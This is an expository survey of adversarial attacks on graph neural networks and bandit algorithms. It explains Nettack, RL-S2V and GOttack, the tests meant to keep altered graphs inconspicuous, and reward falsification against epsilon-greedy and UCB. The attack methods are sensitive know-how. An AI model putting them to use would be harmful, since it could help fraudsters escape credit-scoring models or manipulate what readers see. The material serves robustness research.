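# Adversarial attacks on graph neural networks and bandit algorithms

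## Graph neural networks, bandit algorithms and the ways to attack them

An adversarial attack deliberately changes a machine-learning system's data to cause errors that suit the attacker. The best-known examples target image classifiers, but other kinds of learner are also vulnerable. A graph neural network predicts labels for the nodes of a graph, or for whole graphs, by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. An attacker can mislead it by changing a few links or features. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only the reward for that choice. An attacker can steer its choices by falsifying some of those rewards.

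Graph neural networks and bandit algorithms are both used where someone can gain by misleading them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a credit-scoring system in which fraudsters fake connections with high-credit customers to escape detection. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who manipulates a news site's article-choosing algorithm so that readers of one political leaning keep receiving articles that confirm their opinions.

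### Classifying the nodes of a graph

Most attacks on graph models target node classification, in which a few nodes in a single graph have known labels and the model predicts the rest. A standard test case is Cora, a citation network of 2,708 documents joined by 5,429 citation links. Each document belongs to one of seven classes and has a 1,433-entry feature vector that records its words. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), now the standard simple graph neural network, and trained it on such graphs with only 20 labelled documents per class. For Cora, that is 140 labels, about 5 per cent of the nodes.

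The data consist of a feature matrix $X$, with one row per node, and an adjacency matrix $A$, with a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and a 0 otherwise. Kipf and Welling ignored the direction of citations, so their $A$ is symmetric. Some earlier methods used the edges to add a penalty to the training objective whenever two linked nodes received different predictions. Kipf and Welling objected that such a penalty relies on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label, although an edge may carry other information. They instead made the adjacency matrix part of the network's computation.

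This and nearly all later graph neural networks follow a general scheme called message passing. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, describes each round as three operations. First, every neighbour $u$ of a node $v$ sends a message computed from the current representations of $u$ and $v$ and any features of the edge between them. An aggregation step then combines the messages, and an update step merges the result with $v$'s current representation. Because a node's neighbours have no particular order, the aggregation must give the same result in any order, which is why sums, means and maxima are the most common choices. All nodes share the same trained functions.

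In a GCN the aggregation is a degree-weighted average. The two-layer version, which most attack studies take as their starting point, is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\hat{A}\,X\,W^{(0)}\big)\,W^{(1)}\Big), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,(A+I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives each node an edge to itself, so its own features enter the average. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ contains the node degrees, including the self-edges. The network learns the weight matrices $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns each node's final scores into probabilities over the classes, so $Z_{vc}$ is the probability that node $v$ belongs to class $c$. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimize $-\sum_v \ln Z_{v,c_v}$, where the sum runs over the labelled nodes and $c_v$ is the label of $v$.

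The normalised adjacency matrix $\hat{A}$ sets the weight of each neighbour. For two linked nodes $i$ and $j$, its entry is $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$, where $\tilde d$ is a node's degree including its self-edge. A document with three citation links has $\tilde d = 4$, so its own features receive a weight of 1/4. A neighbour with no other links has $\tilde d = 2$ and receives $1/\sqrt{8}$, about 0.35, while a heavily cited neighbour with 99 links receives $1/\sqrt{400}$, or 0.05. The weights need not add up to one, so the result is only loosely an average. A false link between two sparsely connected nodes therefore carries a lot of weight.

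Written out for a single node $v$, the formula shows how far away the influences on a prediction can lie:

$$Z_v = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{u} \hat{A}_{vu}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{w} \hat{A}_{uw}\, x_w W^{(0)}\Big) W^{(1)}\Big).$$

The outer sum runs over $v$ and its neighbours, and the inner sum runs over each of those nodes and their neighbours. If the weights in $\hat{A}$ are held fixed, the prediction for $v$ depends only on the features of nodes within two steps of it, or within $L$ steps for a network of $L$ layers. An attacker can thus change the prediction for a document by altering its neighbours, or their neighbours, without altering the document itself. Adding an edge from a node two steps away to one further out also has some effect, because it raises the nearer node's degree and so lowers a weight in $\hat{A}$.

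Using the graph greatly improves accuracy. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer network that used only the features scored 0.559, while a two-layer GCN scored 0.798. A single layer gave most of the gain, with scores of 0.531 and 0.708. When labels are this scarce, averaging over linked documents supplies information that the text of one document lacks, so much of the model's accuracy depends on the edges being genuine. In a heterophilic graph, where linked nodes mostly have different labels, the same averaging mixes the classes together and can reduce accuracy.

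Kipf and Welling used only 20 labels per class, but they trained on the feature vectors and edges of every node, including the nodes on which they later measured accuracy. This is transductive learning, in which the test nodes are present during training and only their labels are missing. In the more familiar inductive setting, a model learns from one set of examples and is then applied to new ones. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* that an attacker who tampers with a test node in a transductive setting also tampers with the training data, so the model that makes the prediction will have learned from the altered graph.

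### Learning from clicks

A bandit algorithm starts with no data set and collects its data by acting. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates this with a news site. Each time a reader arrives, the site picks an article to show and observes whether the reader clicks. Each article is called an arm, after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits". A click gives a reward of 1 and no click a reward of 0, so the mean reward $\mu(a)$ of article $a$ is its click-through rate.

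The example is close to how bandits are used in practice. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) used a contextual bandit, which also takes account of what the site knows about the reader, for a module on Yahoo's front page. They tested their algorithm on a record of more than 33 million events. In *LOLA* (2024), a paper on content experiments, the arms are alternative headlines for the same article.

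In the basic model, the stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed reward distribution unknown to the algorithm, and every reward is an independent draw from the chosen arm's distribution. The algorithm never learns whether the reader would have clicked on a different article, so it has to divide its rounds between exploration (trying arms to learn about them) and exploitation (choosing the arm that looks best so far).

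The usual yardstick is regret, the reward lost by not having chosen the best arm every time. If $\mu^*$ is the highest mean reward and $a_t$ the arm chosen in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Suppose the best article has a click-through rate of 6 per cent and another has 4 per cent. Each showing of the weaker article adds 0.02 to the regret, so a site that showed only that article to 10,000 readers would lose 200 clicks on average. An algorithm does well if its regret grows more slowly than $T$. The share of rounds in which it chooses inferior arms then shrinks towards zero, which benefits the site as long as the rewards are real.

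The algorithm known as epsilon-greedy explores by chance. Let $\hat\mu_a$ be the average reward that arm $a$ has brought so far. In round $t$ the algorithm chooses

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \text{an arm drawn uniformly at random} & \text{with probability } \epsilon_t,\\ \arg\max_a \hat\mu_a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A site with $\epsilon_t = 0.1$ would show one reader in ten a random article and the others the current favourite. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, note that a constant $\epsilon$ makes regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, because the site keeps showing random articles long after it has found the best one. They let $\epsilon_t$ fall in proportion to $1/t$ and prove that regret then grows only logarithmically. The schedule needs tuning, and in their simulations performance fell quickly when they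 chose its constant badly.

Upper confidence bound algorithms, UCB for short, explore where they know least. Auer and colleagues' version, UCB1, first tries each arm once and after that chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left(\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}\right),$$

where $n_a$ is the number of times it has chosen arm $a$. The first term is the empirical mean. The second is an exploration bonus, which shrinks as the algorithm tries the arm more often and creeps up, very slowly, while it leaves the arm alone. Imagine that a site has shown article A to 1,000 readers and received 50 clicks, and article B to 50 readers and received 2 clicks. Article A has the better average, 0.05 against 0.04. But its bonus is about 0.12 and that of B is about 0.53, so UCB1 shows B next. As Slivkins explains the rule, an arm can have a high index because its average is high or because the algorithm has barely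 explored it, and either is a reason to choose it.

Auer and colleagues proved that in $n$ rounds, UCB1 chooses an arm whose mean lies $\Delta$ below the best at most $8\ln n/\Delta^2$ times on average, plus a small constant. This bound grows only logarithmically with $n$, but it can still be large for a news site. If $\Delta$ is 0.02, it allows about 276,000 showings of the weaker article to the first million readers. Jun and colleagues use a variant with the same logic for rewards that need not lie between 0 and 1. Its bonus is $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln t/n_a}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards.

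Epsilon-greedy and UCB1 use the observed rewards only to compute each arm's running average. Neither algorithm checks where a reward came from, and because they receive rewards only for the arms they choose, they have little to compare a suspicious reward with.

In the older literature, an "adversarial bandit" is a learning problem in which the rewards may follow any pattern, as if an opponent had chosen them, and the algorithm tries to do well on the rewards it receives. In an attack on a stochastic bandit, by contrast, the genuine rewards have fixed means, and an attacker falsifies them before they reach the algorithm. The damage is the genuine clicks the site loses or the article it ends up promoting.

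### The adversarial example in image classification

Much of the vocabulary of attacks comes from work on images. An adversarial example is a picture that a person would still recognise but that a trained classifier gets wrong. Let $x$ be the pixel values, $y$ the correct label and $\ell$ the loss, a number that is large when the classifier $f$ is badly wrong. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that makes $\ell(f(x+\delta),y)$ large while changing no pixel by more than a small amount $\eta$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, so the attacker moves all of them slightly in those directions. One common method, projected gradient descent, repeats this step many times and moves any pixel that has changed by more than $\eta$ back to the limit. Thousands of pixel changes, each too small to notice, can together change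 the predicted label. Edges in a graph, unlike pixel values, are either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change them by small amounts.

### What the attacker can choose

Jin and colleagues put most attacks on node classification into one optimisation problem. The attacker replaces the graph $(A,X)$ by an altered graph $(A',X')$ so as to solve

$$\min_{A',X'} \sum_{v \in V_t} \ell_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A',X')_v,\; y_v\big),$$

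where $V_t$ is the set of nodes under attack, $y_v$ the label of node $v$, $\theta^*$ the weights of the trained model, and $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ a loss that is small when the model errs; the negative of the training loss will do. The various kinds of attack differ in how they fill in this formula.

In an evasion attack, the model has already learned its weights $\theta^*$ from the clean graph, and the attacker alters only the input. In a poisoning attack, the model learns from the altered graph, so $\theta^*$ depends on $A'$ and $X'$. Poisoning is much harder to compute, because evaluating a candidate change exactly requires retraining the model. Zügner and colleagues argue that poisoning is nevertheless the realistic case for transductive node classification, and treat evasion as a simpler variant. The distinction hardly applies to bandit algorithms, because they never stop learning and any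 false reward therefore counts as poisoning.

Attackers also differ in their goals. A targeted attack aims at particular nodes, often just one, such as a fraudster's account, while an untargeted attack tries to lower the accuracy over all test nodes. For a single node $v$, researchers usually measure progress by the classification margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. The attacker of a bandit algorithm usually tries to make it choose a particular inferior arm, called the target arm, nearly always.

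The labels white-box, grey-box and black-box describe how much the attacker knows, though papers do not always define them the same way. Under Jin and colleagues' definitions, a white-box attacker knows everything, including the weights of the victim model, the model under attack. A grey-box attacker lacks the weights but has the training data and its labels, and so can train a surrogate model, attack it with white-box methods and hope that the altered graph also misleads the victim. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the training labels, but can see the graph and query the model for its outputs. Few real attackers know the weights, but the white-box setting is still useful because a model that withstands the best-informed attacker should also withstand weaker ones, provided the test used a good attack.

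The attacker may add and remove edges (a structure attack), change the attributes of nodes (a feature attack), or add new nodes and link them to existing ones (node injection). Researchers have favoured edge changes. Of the fourteen entries in Jin and colleagues' table of representative attacks, eleven involve adding or deleting edges and one involves injecting nodes. Node injection is arguably the easiest to imagine in practice, since anyone can open fake accounts on a social network but few people can delete a friendship between two strangers. Zügner and colleagues add a distinction that applies only to linked data. In a direct attack, the attacker manipulates the target node itself. In an influencer attack, the attacker controls only other nodes, such as hijacked accounts, and reaches the target through message passing.

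Without some limit the attacker could simply rewrite the graph, so studies set a budget $\Delta$, the largest number of changes allowed. Zügner and colleagues count

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \;\le\; \Delta,$$

which gives one unit for each altered feature entry (features here are 0 or 1) and one for each edge added or removed. The condition $u<v$ is there so that an undirected edge counts once. Jin and colleagues' general formula counts changed matrix entries, and in a symmetric matrix each edge occupies two, so the same number can stand for different amounts of tampering in different papers. A count is also a poor measure of how conspicuous a change is. For images, a limit per pixel roughly guarantees that nobody notices. Nobody can inspect a large graph by eye, and ten new edges may vanish among the links of a well-connected node but stand out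 on a node that had two. Zügner and colleagues therefore required in addition that the altered graph keep certain statistical properties of the original.

The attacker of a bandit algorithm intervenes at a different point, between the environment and the algorithm. In each round of the model of Jun and colleagues, the algorithm chooses arm $a_t$ and the environment produces a genuine reward $r_t^0$. The attacker sees both and passes on $r_t = r_t^0 - \alpha_t$, which the algorithm receives with no indication of interference. Neither the algorithm nor the attacker is given the true mean rewards. An attacker who had them could work out at once how far to lower each arm's rewards. On a news site, such an attacker might intervene where the system matches clicks to the articles shown, or where it passes the matched records to the component that updates the algorithm. The attack cost is the sum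 $\sum_t |\alpha_t|$, with no budget fixed in advance. An attack succeeds if the algorithm chooses the target arm in all but a vanishing share of the $T$ rounds, and the question is how slowly the cost can grow with $T$.

### What kinds of evidence there are

The graph literature is mostly experimental. A researcher takes a benchmark such as Cora, runs an attack within a stated budget against a GCN or a model meant to be more robust, and reports how many predictions changed. A successful attack is solid evidence that the model is vulnerable on that graph, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it is robust, because a better attack may exist. Researchers have therefore retested published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Experiments on citation networks also don't show whether a document's correct label should stay the same once its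 citations have changed. Researchers can check this on synthetic graphs, which are generated by a known rule. The literature also includes proofs, called certificates, that no attack within a given budget can change a particular prediction.

Research on bandit algorithms relies mainly on theorems about how much manipulation an attack requires and how much corruption a robust algorithm can withstand, with simulations as support. Jun and colleagues, for example, prove their bounds and then illustrate the attack on epsilon-greedy by simulating a two-armed problem with normally distributed rewards. A theorem covers every problem that meets its assumptions, including attacks and reward patterns that no experimenter would have thought to try. But these theorems make demanding assumptions, including fixed reward distributions, independent draws and, in the basic model, an attacker who can read and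 rewrite every reward. Whether an outsider could gain that access to a news site depends on how the site collects its clicks, and answering that requires evidence from recorded traffic and real platforms.

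## Experiments that change the prediction for one node

In 2018 two research groups, working in parallel, published attacks that make a graph neural network misclassify a chosen node after a few changes to the graph. Zügner and colleagues tested their attack, Nettack, on models they retrained on the altered data. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, trained an attacker that needs only the labels a model predicts. Changing a few edges can change a node's prediction partly because a graph convolutional network (GCN) gives a large weight to neighbours that have few connections.

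### Three false edges against four genuine ones

In a GCN with one layer and no ReLU, a node's class scores are a weighted sum over its neighbours. In this example, there are two classes, and the target node has four neighbours, all of its own class and each with eight links. The target's own features favour neither class, so its self-edge contributes nothing. Every neighbour adds its weight to the score of its own class. The attacker can link the target to nodes of the other class.

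If the model took a plain average, every neighbour would count equally. Four false edges would produce a tie, so the attacker would need five.

In a GCN, neighbour $u$ of target $v$ has the weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_v \tilde d_u}$. The factor $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_v}$ shrinks as the target gains edges, but it scales both classes' scores equally, so it doesn't affect which is higher. Without that factor, the four genuine neighbours, with eight links each, have $\tilde d_u = 9$ and weigh $1/3$ each, or 1.33 in total. The attacker picks partners that had a single link. The false edge gives each a second one, so $\tilde d_u = 3$ and each weighs $1/\sqrt3$, about 0.58. Two partners total only 1.15, but three total 1.73, which flips the prediction.

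The number of edges the attacker must add depends heavily on how many links the chosen partners already have. Partners with eight links would weigh 0.32 each, and the attacker would again need five. With partners that had 99 links, the attacker would need fourteen. Deleting an edge to a genuine neighbour removes just 0.33 from the correct class, so adding an edge has more effect here than deleting one.

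The attacker also needs more edges when the target has more neighbours. If the target has $n$ genuine neighbours with eight links each, the attacker must add more than $n/\sqrt3$ edges to partners that had one link each before the attack. That means one edge for a target with one neighbour, three for four neighbours and twelve for twenty. An attacker with a fixed budget will therefore succeed first against nodes with few links.

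### How Nettack searches for changes

Real GCNs have at least one more layer, a ReLU and weights that depend on the training data. Zügner and colleagues wanted an attack that still works after the victim has learned from the altered graph, which gives a problem with two levels:

$$\max_{A',X'}\;\max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}\big(\ln Z^*_{v,c}-\ln Z^*_{v,c_{\text{old}}}\big),\qquad Z^*=f_{\theta^*}(A',X'),\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;A',X').$$

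Here $c_{\text{old}}$ is the target's original class and $L$ is the training loss. The outer level maximizes, over altered graphs, the gap by which some wrong class beats the original one. The inner level retrains the model on each candidate graph. An exact search is infeasible because, in a graph of 2,810 nodes, there are more than $10^{15}$ ways to change just five of the target's possible edges.

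Nettack attacks a surrogate model instead. Without the ReLU, the two weight matrices of a GCN merge into a single matrix $W$, and the model becomes $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^2XW)$. The attacker trains $W$ once on the clean graph and then holds it fixed. Because softmax leaves the differences between log-probabilities unchanged, the attacker can drop it and maximise

$$\mathcal L_s=\max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}[\hat A^2XW]_{v,c}-[\hat A^2XW]_{v,c_{\text{old}}}.$$

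A positive $\mathcal L_s$ means that the surrogate misclassifies the target. Nettack searches greedily. In each round it computes $\mathcal L_s$ for every permitted edge or feature change on its own and makes the change with the highest value, repeating this until it has used up the budget. This search can miss pairs of changes that work only in combination. The victim model trains on the altered graph only after the search ends, so every reported success also depends on the attack transferring from the surrogate to a different model.

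The method is fast because a change to one edge affects few of the numbers in $\mathcal L_s$. While the attacker considers edges, $XW$ stays constant and only the target's row of $\hat A^2$ matters. Its entry for another node $u$ is

$$[\hat A^2]_{vu}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v\tilde d_u}}\left(\frac{a_{vu}}{\tilde d_v}+\frac{a_{vu}}{\tilde d_u}+\sum_{k\neq u,v}\frac{a_{vk}\,a_{ku}}{\tilde d_k}\right),$$

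where $a_{vu}$ is 1 if the two nodes share an edge and 0 otherwise. The sum covers their common neighbours. Adding or removing an edge between nodes $m$ and $n$ alters the degrees of those two nodes, possibly $a_{vu}$ itself, and at most two terms of the sum. Zügner and colleagues subtract the old terms and add the new ones. This takes the same small number of operations for each entry however large the graph is, and they have to update entries only for nodes within two steps of the target.

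Feature changes are even easier to score. For a fixed rival class $c$, switching on word $i$ in document $u$ raises the surrogate loss by $[\hat A^2]_{vu}(W_{ic}-W_{ic_{\text{old}}})$. The attacker therefore looks for a word whose surrogate weight is much larger for $c$ than for $c_{\text{old}}$, in a document with a large $[\hat A^2]_{vu}$ for the target $v$.

With two layers, as in the small example, a new partner's direct weight falls as its degree rises. It falls even faster here because the partner's degree appears twice in the denominator of the formula for $[\hat A^2]_{vu}$, although the partner's own neighbours now contribute too. *DeepInsight* (2021) analyses Nettack's objective and also finds that the attack tends to give the target new neighbours of small degree and to increase the number of neighbours it shares with other nodes.

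### Reaching the target through other nodes

Nettack can carry out both direct and influencer attacks. It may alter only the features of a chosen set of attacker nodes and the edges that touch at least one of them. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. For influencer attacks, Zügner and colleagues used five randomly chosen neighbours of the target in their experiments.

An influencer attack has to change the messages the target receives. The attacker can, for example, link a genuine neighbour to several nodes of another class, or change the words in that neighbour's document. The neighbour's weight then scales the effect on the target, and the genuine neighbours outside the attacker's control still send their usual messages. Such attacks should therefore need more changes, and in the experiments they did.

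### Two tests of whether anyone would notice

To keep the altered graph inconspicuous, Zügner and colleagues let Nettack make only those changes that pass two tests.

One test concerns the degree distribution, that is, how many nodes have one link, two links and so on. In many real networks the share of nodes with degree $d$ falls roughly as $d^{-\alpha}$, a power law. Using the $n$ nodes whose degree is at least $d_{\min}$, they estimate

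$$\alpha\approx 1+n\left[\sum_i \ln\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\tfrac12}\right]^{-1}.$$

They compute the estimate for the original graph, for the altered graph and for the degrees of both together. A likelihood-ratio statistic $\Lambda$ then measures how much better two separate power laws fit than one common law, and Nettack rejects any change that would raise $\Lambda$ above about 0.004. (Zügner and colleagues later corrected a sign in the likelihood formula, in both the paper and the code.)

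The threshold is deliberately strict. Two independent samples from the same power law would exceed it 95 per cent of the time. The altered graph can stay below it because it starts as a copy of the original, for which $\Lambda$ is zero, and changes one edge at a time. The test also measures only the graph as a whole. A document that goes from three links to six may stand out to anyone who examines it, even if the distribution over thousands of documents hardly changes.

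The other test asks whether a new word fits the document. Zügner and colleagues build a second graph in which two words share an edge if they have ever occurred in the same document. They imagine someone who starts at a random word of document $u$ and takes one random step in this word graph. If $S_u$ is the set of words in the document, $E_{ij}$ is 1 when words $i$ and $j$ have occurred together, and $d_j$ is the number of words that have occurred with $j$, the chance of arriving at word $i$ is

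$$p(i\mid S_u)=\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}.$$

The attacker may add word $i$ only if this chance exceeds half of its maximum possible value, which a word reaches if it has occurred with every word in the document. Dividing by $d_j$ gives little weight to links to common words, which occur with almost every other word. The attacker may always remove words, because this creates no new combinations.

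On a graph of machine-learning papers, this test changed which words Nettack altered, though the attacks still succeeded. Without the tests, the words it altered most often in neural-network papers included "david", which had never occurred in that class. With the tests, they included "probabilistic" and "bayesian", which had occurred there 25 and 28 times.

### The results of 2018

Zügner and colleagues used two citation networks and a network of political blogs. The citation networks were Cora-ML, a variant of Cora with 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges, and Citeseer, with 2,110 papers and 3,757 edges. The blog network, Polblogs, is smaller but much denser, with 1,222 blogs and 16,714 edges. They labelled 20 per cent of the nodes and used half of these labels for training and half to decide when to stop training.

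Each of five random splits had 40 target nodes, drawn from the test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the ten with the highest classification margin, the ten with the lowest, and twenty chosen at random. The attack budget for each target was its degree plus two. The comparison attacks were a gradient attack borrowed from work on images and a random attack that links the target to nodes with other labels. The table gives the share of targets that a GCN still classified correctly after retraining, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

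| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gradient attack, direct | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random edges, direct | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, through five neighbours | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The direct attack thus caused misclassification rates of 99, 98 and 94 per cent. But the budget of degree plus two was generous, since it is enough to cut all of the target's genuine links and still add two false ones. In the small example above, it would allow six changes when three are enough. Many targets required fewer changes than the budget allowed. When Nettack could change both edges and features, it needed about three changes on average to mislead the surrogate on Cora-ML.

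Nettack's exact scoring of each change helped mainly on Polblogs. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to an edge's value, but an attacker has to add or remove the whole edge. Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradient against the actual change in loss and often found a poor match, sometimes with the wrong sign. The gradient attack still came within two points of Nettack on Cora-ML, but on Polblogs it did worse than choosing edges at random.

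Influencer attacks were much weaker than direct attacks, as expected, but they lowered the GCN's accuracy on all three graphs. On Cora-ML, a direct attack remained effective when the attacker knew only a tenth of the graph, while an influencer attack required the attacker to know about three quarters of it.

The direct attack also lowered the accuracy of models unlike the surrogate. DeepWalk ignores node features and represents each node by the nodes that appear near it on random walks. A classifier built on these representations was right for 82 per cent of the Cora-ML targets before the attack and 2 per cent after it. A deep model called Column Network was more robust, with 17 per cent accuracy on Cora-ML and 47 per cent on Polblogs after the attack. The influencer attack on Polblogs raised DeepWalk's accuracy from 63 to 91 per cent, which suggests that transfer is unreliable when the attacker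 controls only the target's surroundings.

*Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019) found a clearer limit to transfer when it compared attacks on a Facebook network. Nettack was the strongest attack against a GCN, but it got at most 33 per cent of the target nodes past collective classification, an older family of methods that spread label estimates along the edges. An attack designed for those methods did much better against them and was only slightly weaker than Nettack against the GCN. The choice of surrogate therefore helps to determine which models are vulnerable.

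### Which nodes fall first

Zügner and colleagues also sorted their targets by degree. Among nodes with one to five links, the share that the model classified correctly fell from 0.878 to 0.003. Among nodes with more than 100 links, it fell from 1.0 to 0.05. The budget grew with the degree because high-degree nodes are harder to attack. An attacker could make at most seven changes to a target in the lowest group and more than a hundred to one in the highest, so the small gap between the groups understates the difference in difficulty.

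*Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018) tested attacks on a method that learns node representations from the edges alone. The attacker could change three more edges than the target's degree. The attack succeeded against 78 per cent of nodes on Cora, compared with 34 per cent for random changes, and low-degree nodes were again the easiest to misclassify. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) found that the usual choice of 40 targets under-represents high-degree nodes, for which they measured misclassification rates of only 0.05 to 0.28. Results on those 40 targets therefore make attacks look stronger than they would on high-degree nodes.

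*Structack* (2021) tested the effect of the partners' degree on its own. It divided a graph's nodes into ten groups by degree and, for each pair of groups, added random edges between them equal to 5 per cent of the original number of edges. The GCN lost less accuracy when the new edges joined high-degree nodes to each other. Since the edges were otherwise random, this result can't be a by-product of Nettack's search, and it agrees with the weights in $\hat A$.

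### Learning to attack from predicted labels alone

In Nettack, the attacker has the training labels and uses them to train a surrogate model. Dai and colleagues considered attackers with less information. Their main method, RL-S2V, is an evasion attack that sends altered graphs to the victim model and receives only the predicted label, without probabilities.

RL-S2V treats the attack as a game of $m$ moves, each of which adds or deletes one edge. The state is the target node and the graph as altered so far. The attacker receives a reward only after the last move, 1 if the victim misclassifies the target and −1 otherwise. It uses Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, to estimate the final reward for each state $s$ and move, assuming the best moves follow.

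Scoring every possible move would be expensive, since Cora's 2,708 nodes form more than seven million ordered pairs. Dai and colleagues split each move in two. The attacker first chooses one end $u$ of the edge and then the other end $w$, guided by two functions that satisfy

$$Q_1(s,u)=\max_w Q_2(s,u,w).$$

A move then requires about twice as many evaluations as there are nodes, or some 5,400 on Cora. Both functions are graph neural networks shared by all targets, so the attacker can use what it learns on some nodes to attack others.

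In the node experiments, the attacker targeted a GCN and could delete a single edge within two steps of the target node. One of the graphs represented a day of transactions from an online retailer, and its 2.4 million nodes were buyers, sellers and credit cards. The figures are percentage accuracies over all nodes in a test set, so they are not comparable with Nettack's results on 40 chosen targets.

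| Deletion of one edge | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 88.7 |
| Random | 67.6 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 87.4 |
| RL-S2V | 62.7 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 85.4 |
| Best of all possible deletions | 62.5 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 85.2 |

RL-S2V came close to the best that any attacker could do under this limit. A method with access to the model's gradients did no better on Cora, at 71.3 per cent. But a single deletion leaves so few options that an attacker who is allowed to query the victim model could try them all, which also requires only predicted labels.

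In a harder test, RL-S2V attacked 500 further nodes without any queries, using only what it had already learned. On Cora this lowered accuracy from 80.2 to 75.0 per cent. Random deletion lowered it to 78.4 per cent and the best possible deletions to 70.8, so RL-S2V did a little over half of the attainable damage. Some of the GCN's weaknesses must therefore be regular enough to learn from one set of nodes and exploit on another.

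Dai and colleagues found larger effects when the model had to label a whole graph. They generated random graphs with one, two or three disconnected parts and trained a graph neural network to count the parts. The attacker could only make changes that left the true count unchanged. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, RL-S2V cut the accuracy of the best-performing version of the model from 97.9 to 49.5 per cent, while random changes cut it to 85.7 per cent.

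### Choosing partners by their position in the graph

Nettack compares every possible partner for the target node in each round. In *GOttack*, Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025) proposed narrowing these candidates beforehand based on their positions in the graph.

GOttack describes a node's position by counting small connected patterns of up to five nodes, called graphlets. Some positions within a graphlet are interchangeable, like the two ends of a path, and each set of interchangeable positions is called an orbit. There are 30 graphlets and 73 orbits, so each node gets 73 counts of how often it occupies each orbit. Orbit 15 is the end of a five-node path, and orbit 18 is the tip of the long arm in a Y-shaped pattern. GOttack keeps only the nodes for which these two orbits have the highest counts, on average about 23 per cent of a graph. It then chooses among them with the same surrogate loss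 as Nettack. The counting happens once for the whole graph and took 0.17 seconds on Cora.

Alom and colleagues identified these orbits by examining which partners existing attacks choose. On Cora, nodes of this type make up 24 per cent of the graph but received 77 per cent of Nettack's first edges. On Polblogs the shares were 9 and 97.5 per cent. The pattern was much weaker elsewhere. On Pubmed, another citation network, these nodes make up a fifth of the graph and received a quarter of the first edges. On BlogCatalog, a heterophilic network of bloggers, Nettack chose them no more often than by chance. This variation fits poorly with the paper's description of a universal strategy.

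Alom and colleagues explain the preference by distance. Under homophily, nodes far from the target probably have other labels, and nodes at the edge of the graph lead to remote regions. *Structack* found that false edges between distant nodes did more damage to a GCN than edges between nearby ones, which offers some support. However, in Alom and colleagues' measurements, the attack shortened the average path to nodes with other labels by 0.03 steps and to nodes with the same label by 0.02, a very small difference. Degree may account for much of the effect, because a node that is mostly at the end of paths probably has few links, and a GCN would give it a large weight wherever it was.

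When attacks could change only one edge, GOttack had the highest misclassification rate in 7 of 15 combinations of graph and model. Several of these leads were smaller than 0.1 percentage points, while a single target out of the 200 in each combination accounts for 0.5 points. GOttack's median rate across the 15 combinations was 52 per cent, compared with 47 for Nettack. Their means were much closer, at 45.9 per cent for GOttack and 44.8 for Nettack. SGA, an attack that searches only a small subgraph around the target, had a mean of 46.3 per cent.

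GOttack's time savings were also uneven. On BlogCatalog, it took 512 seconds and Nettack took 917, but three other attacks were faster than both. On Pubmed, GOttack was no faster than Nettack, and SGA took less than a third as long. Like standard Nettack, GOttack assumes that the attacker can see the entire graph and all training labels. Alom and colleagues argue that this is plausible where the links are public, as with citations, social media friendships and cryptocurrency transactions.

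## Experiments that lower accuracy across a whole graph

An attacker who wants to lower a model's accuracy across a whole graph has to divide one budget among thousands of nodes. Repeating a targeted attack on each node in turn is slow. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) tried this with Nettack in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, and it had not finished after three days on two of their three graphs. Their own attack, now known as Metattack, estimates how each edge affects what the model learns and therefore its overall accuracy.

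### Differentiating through training

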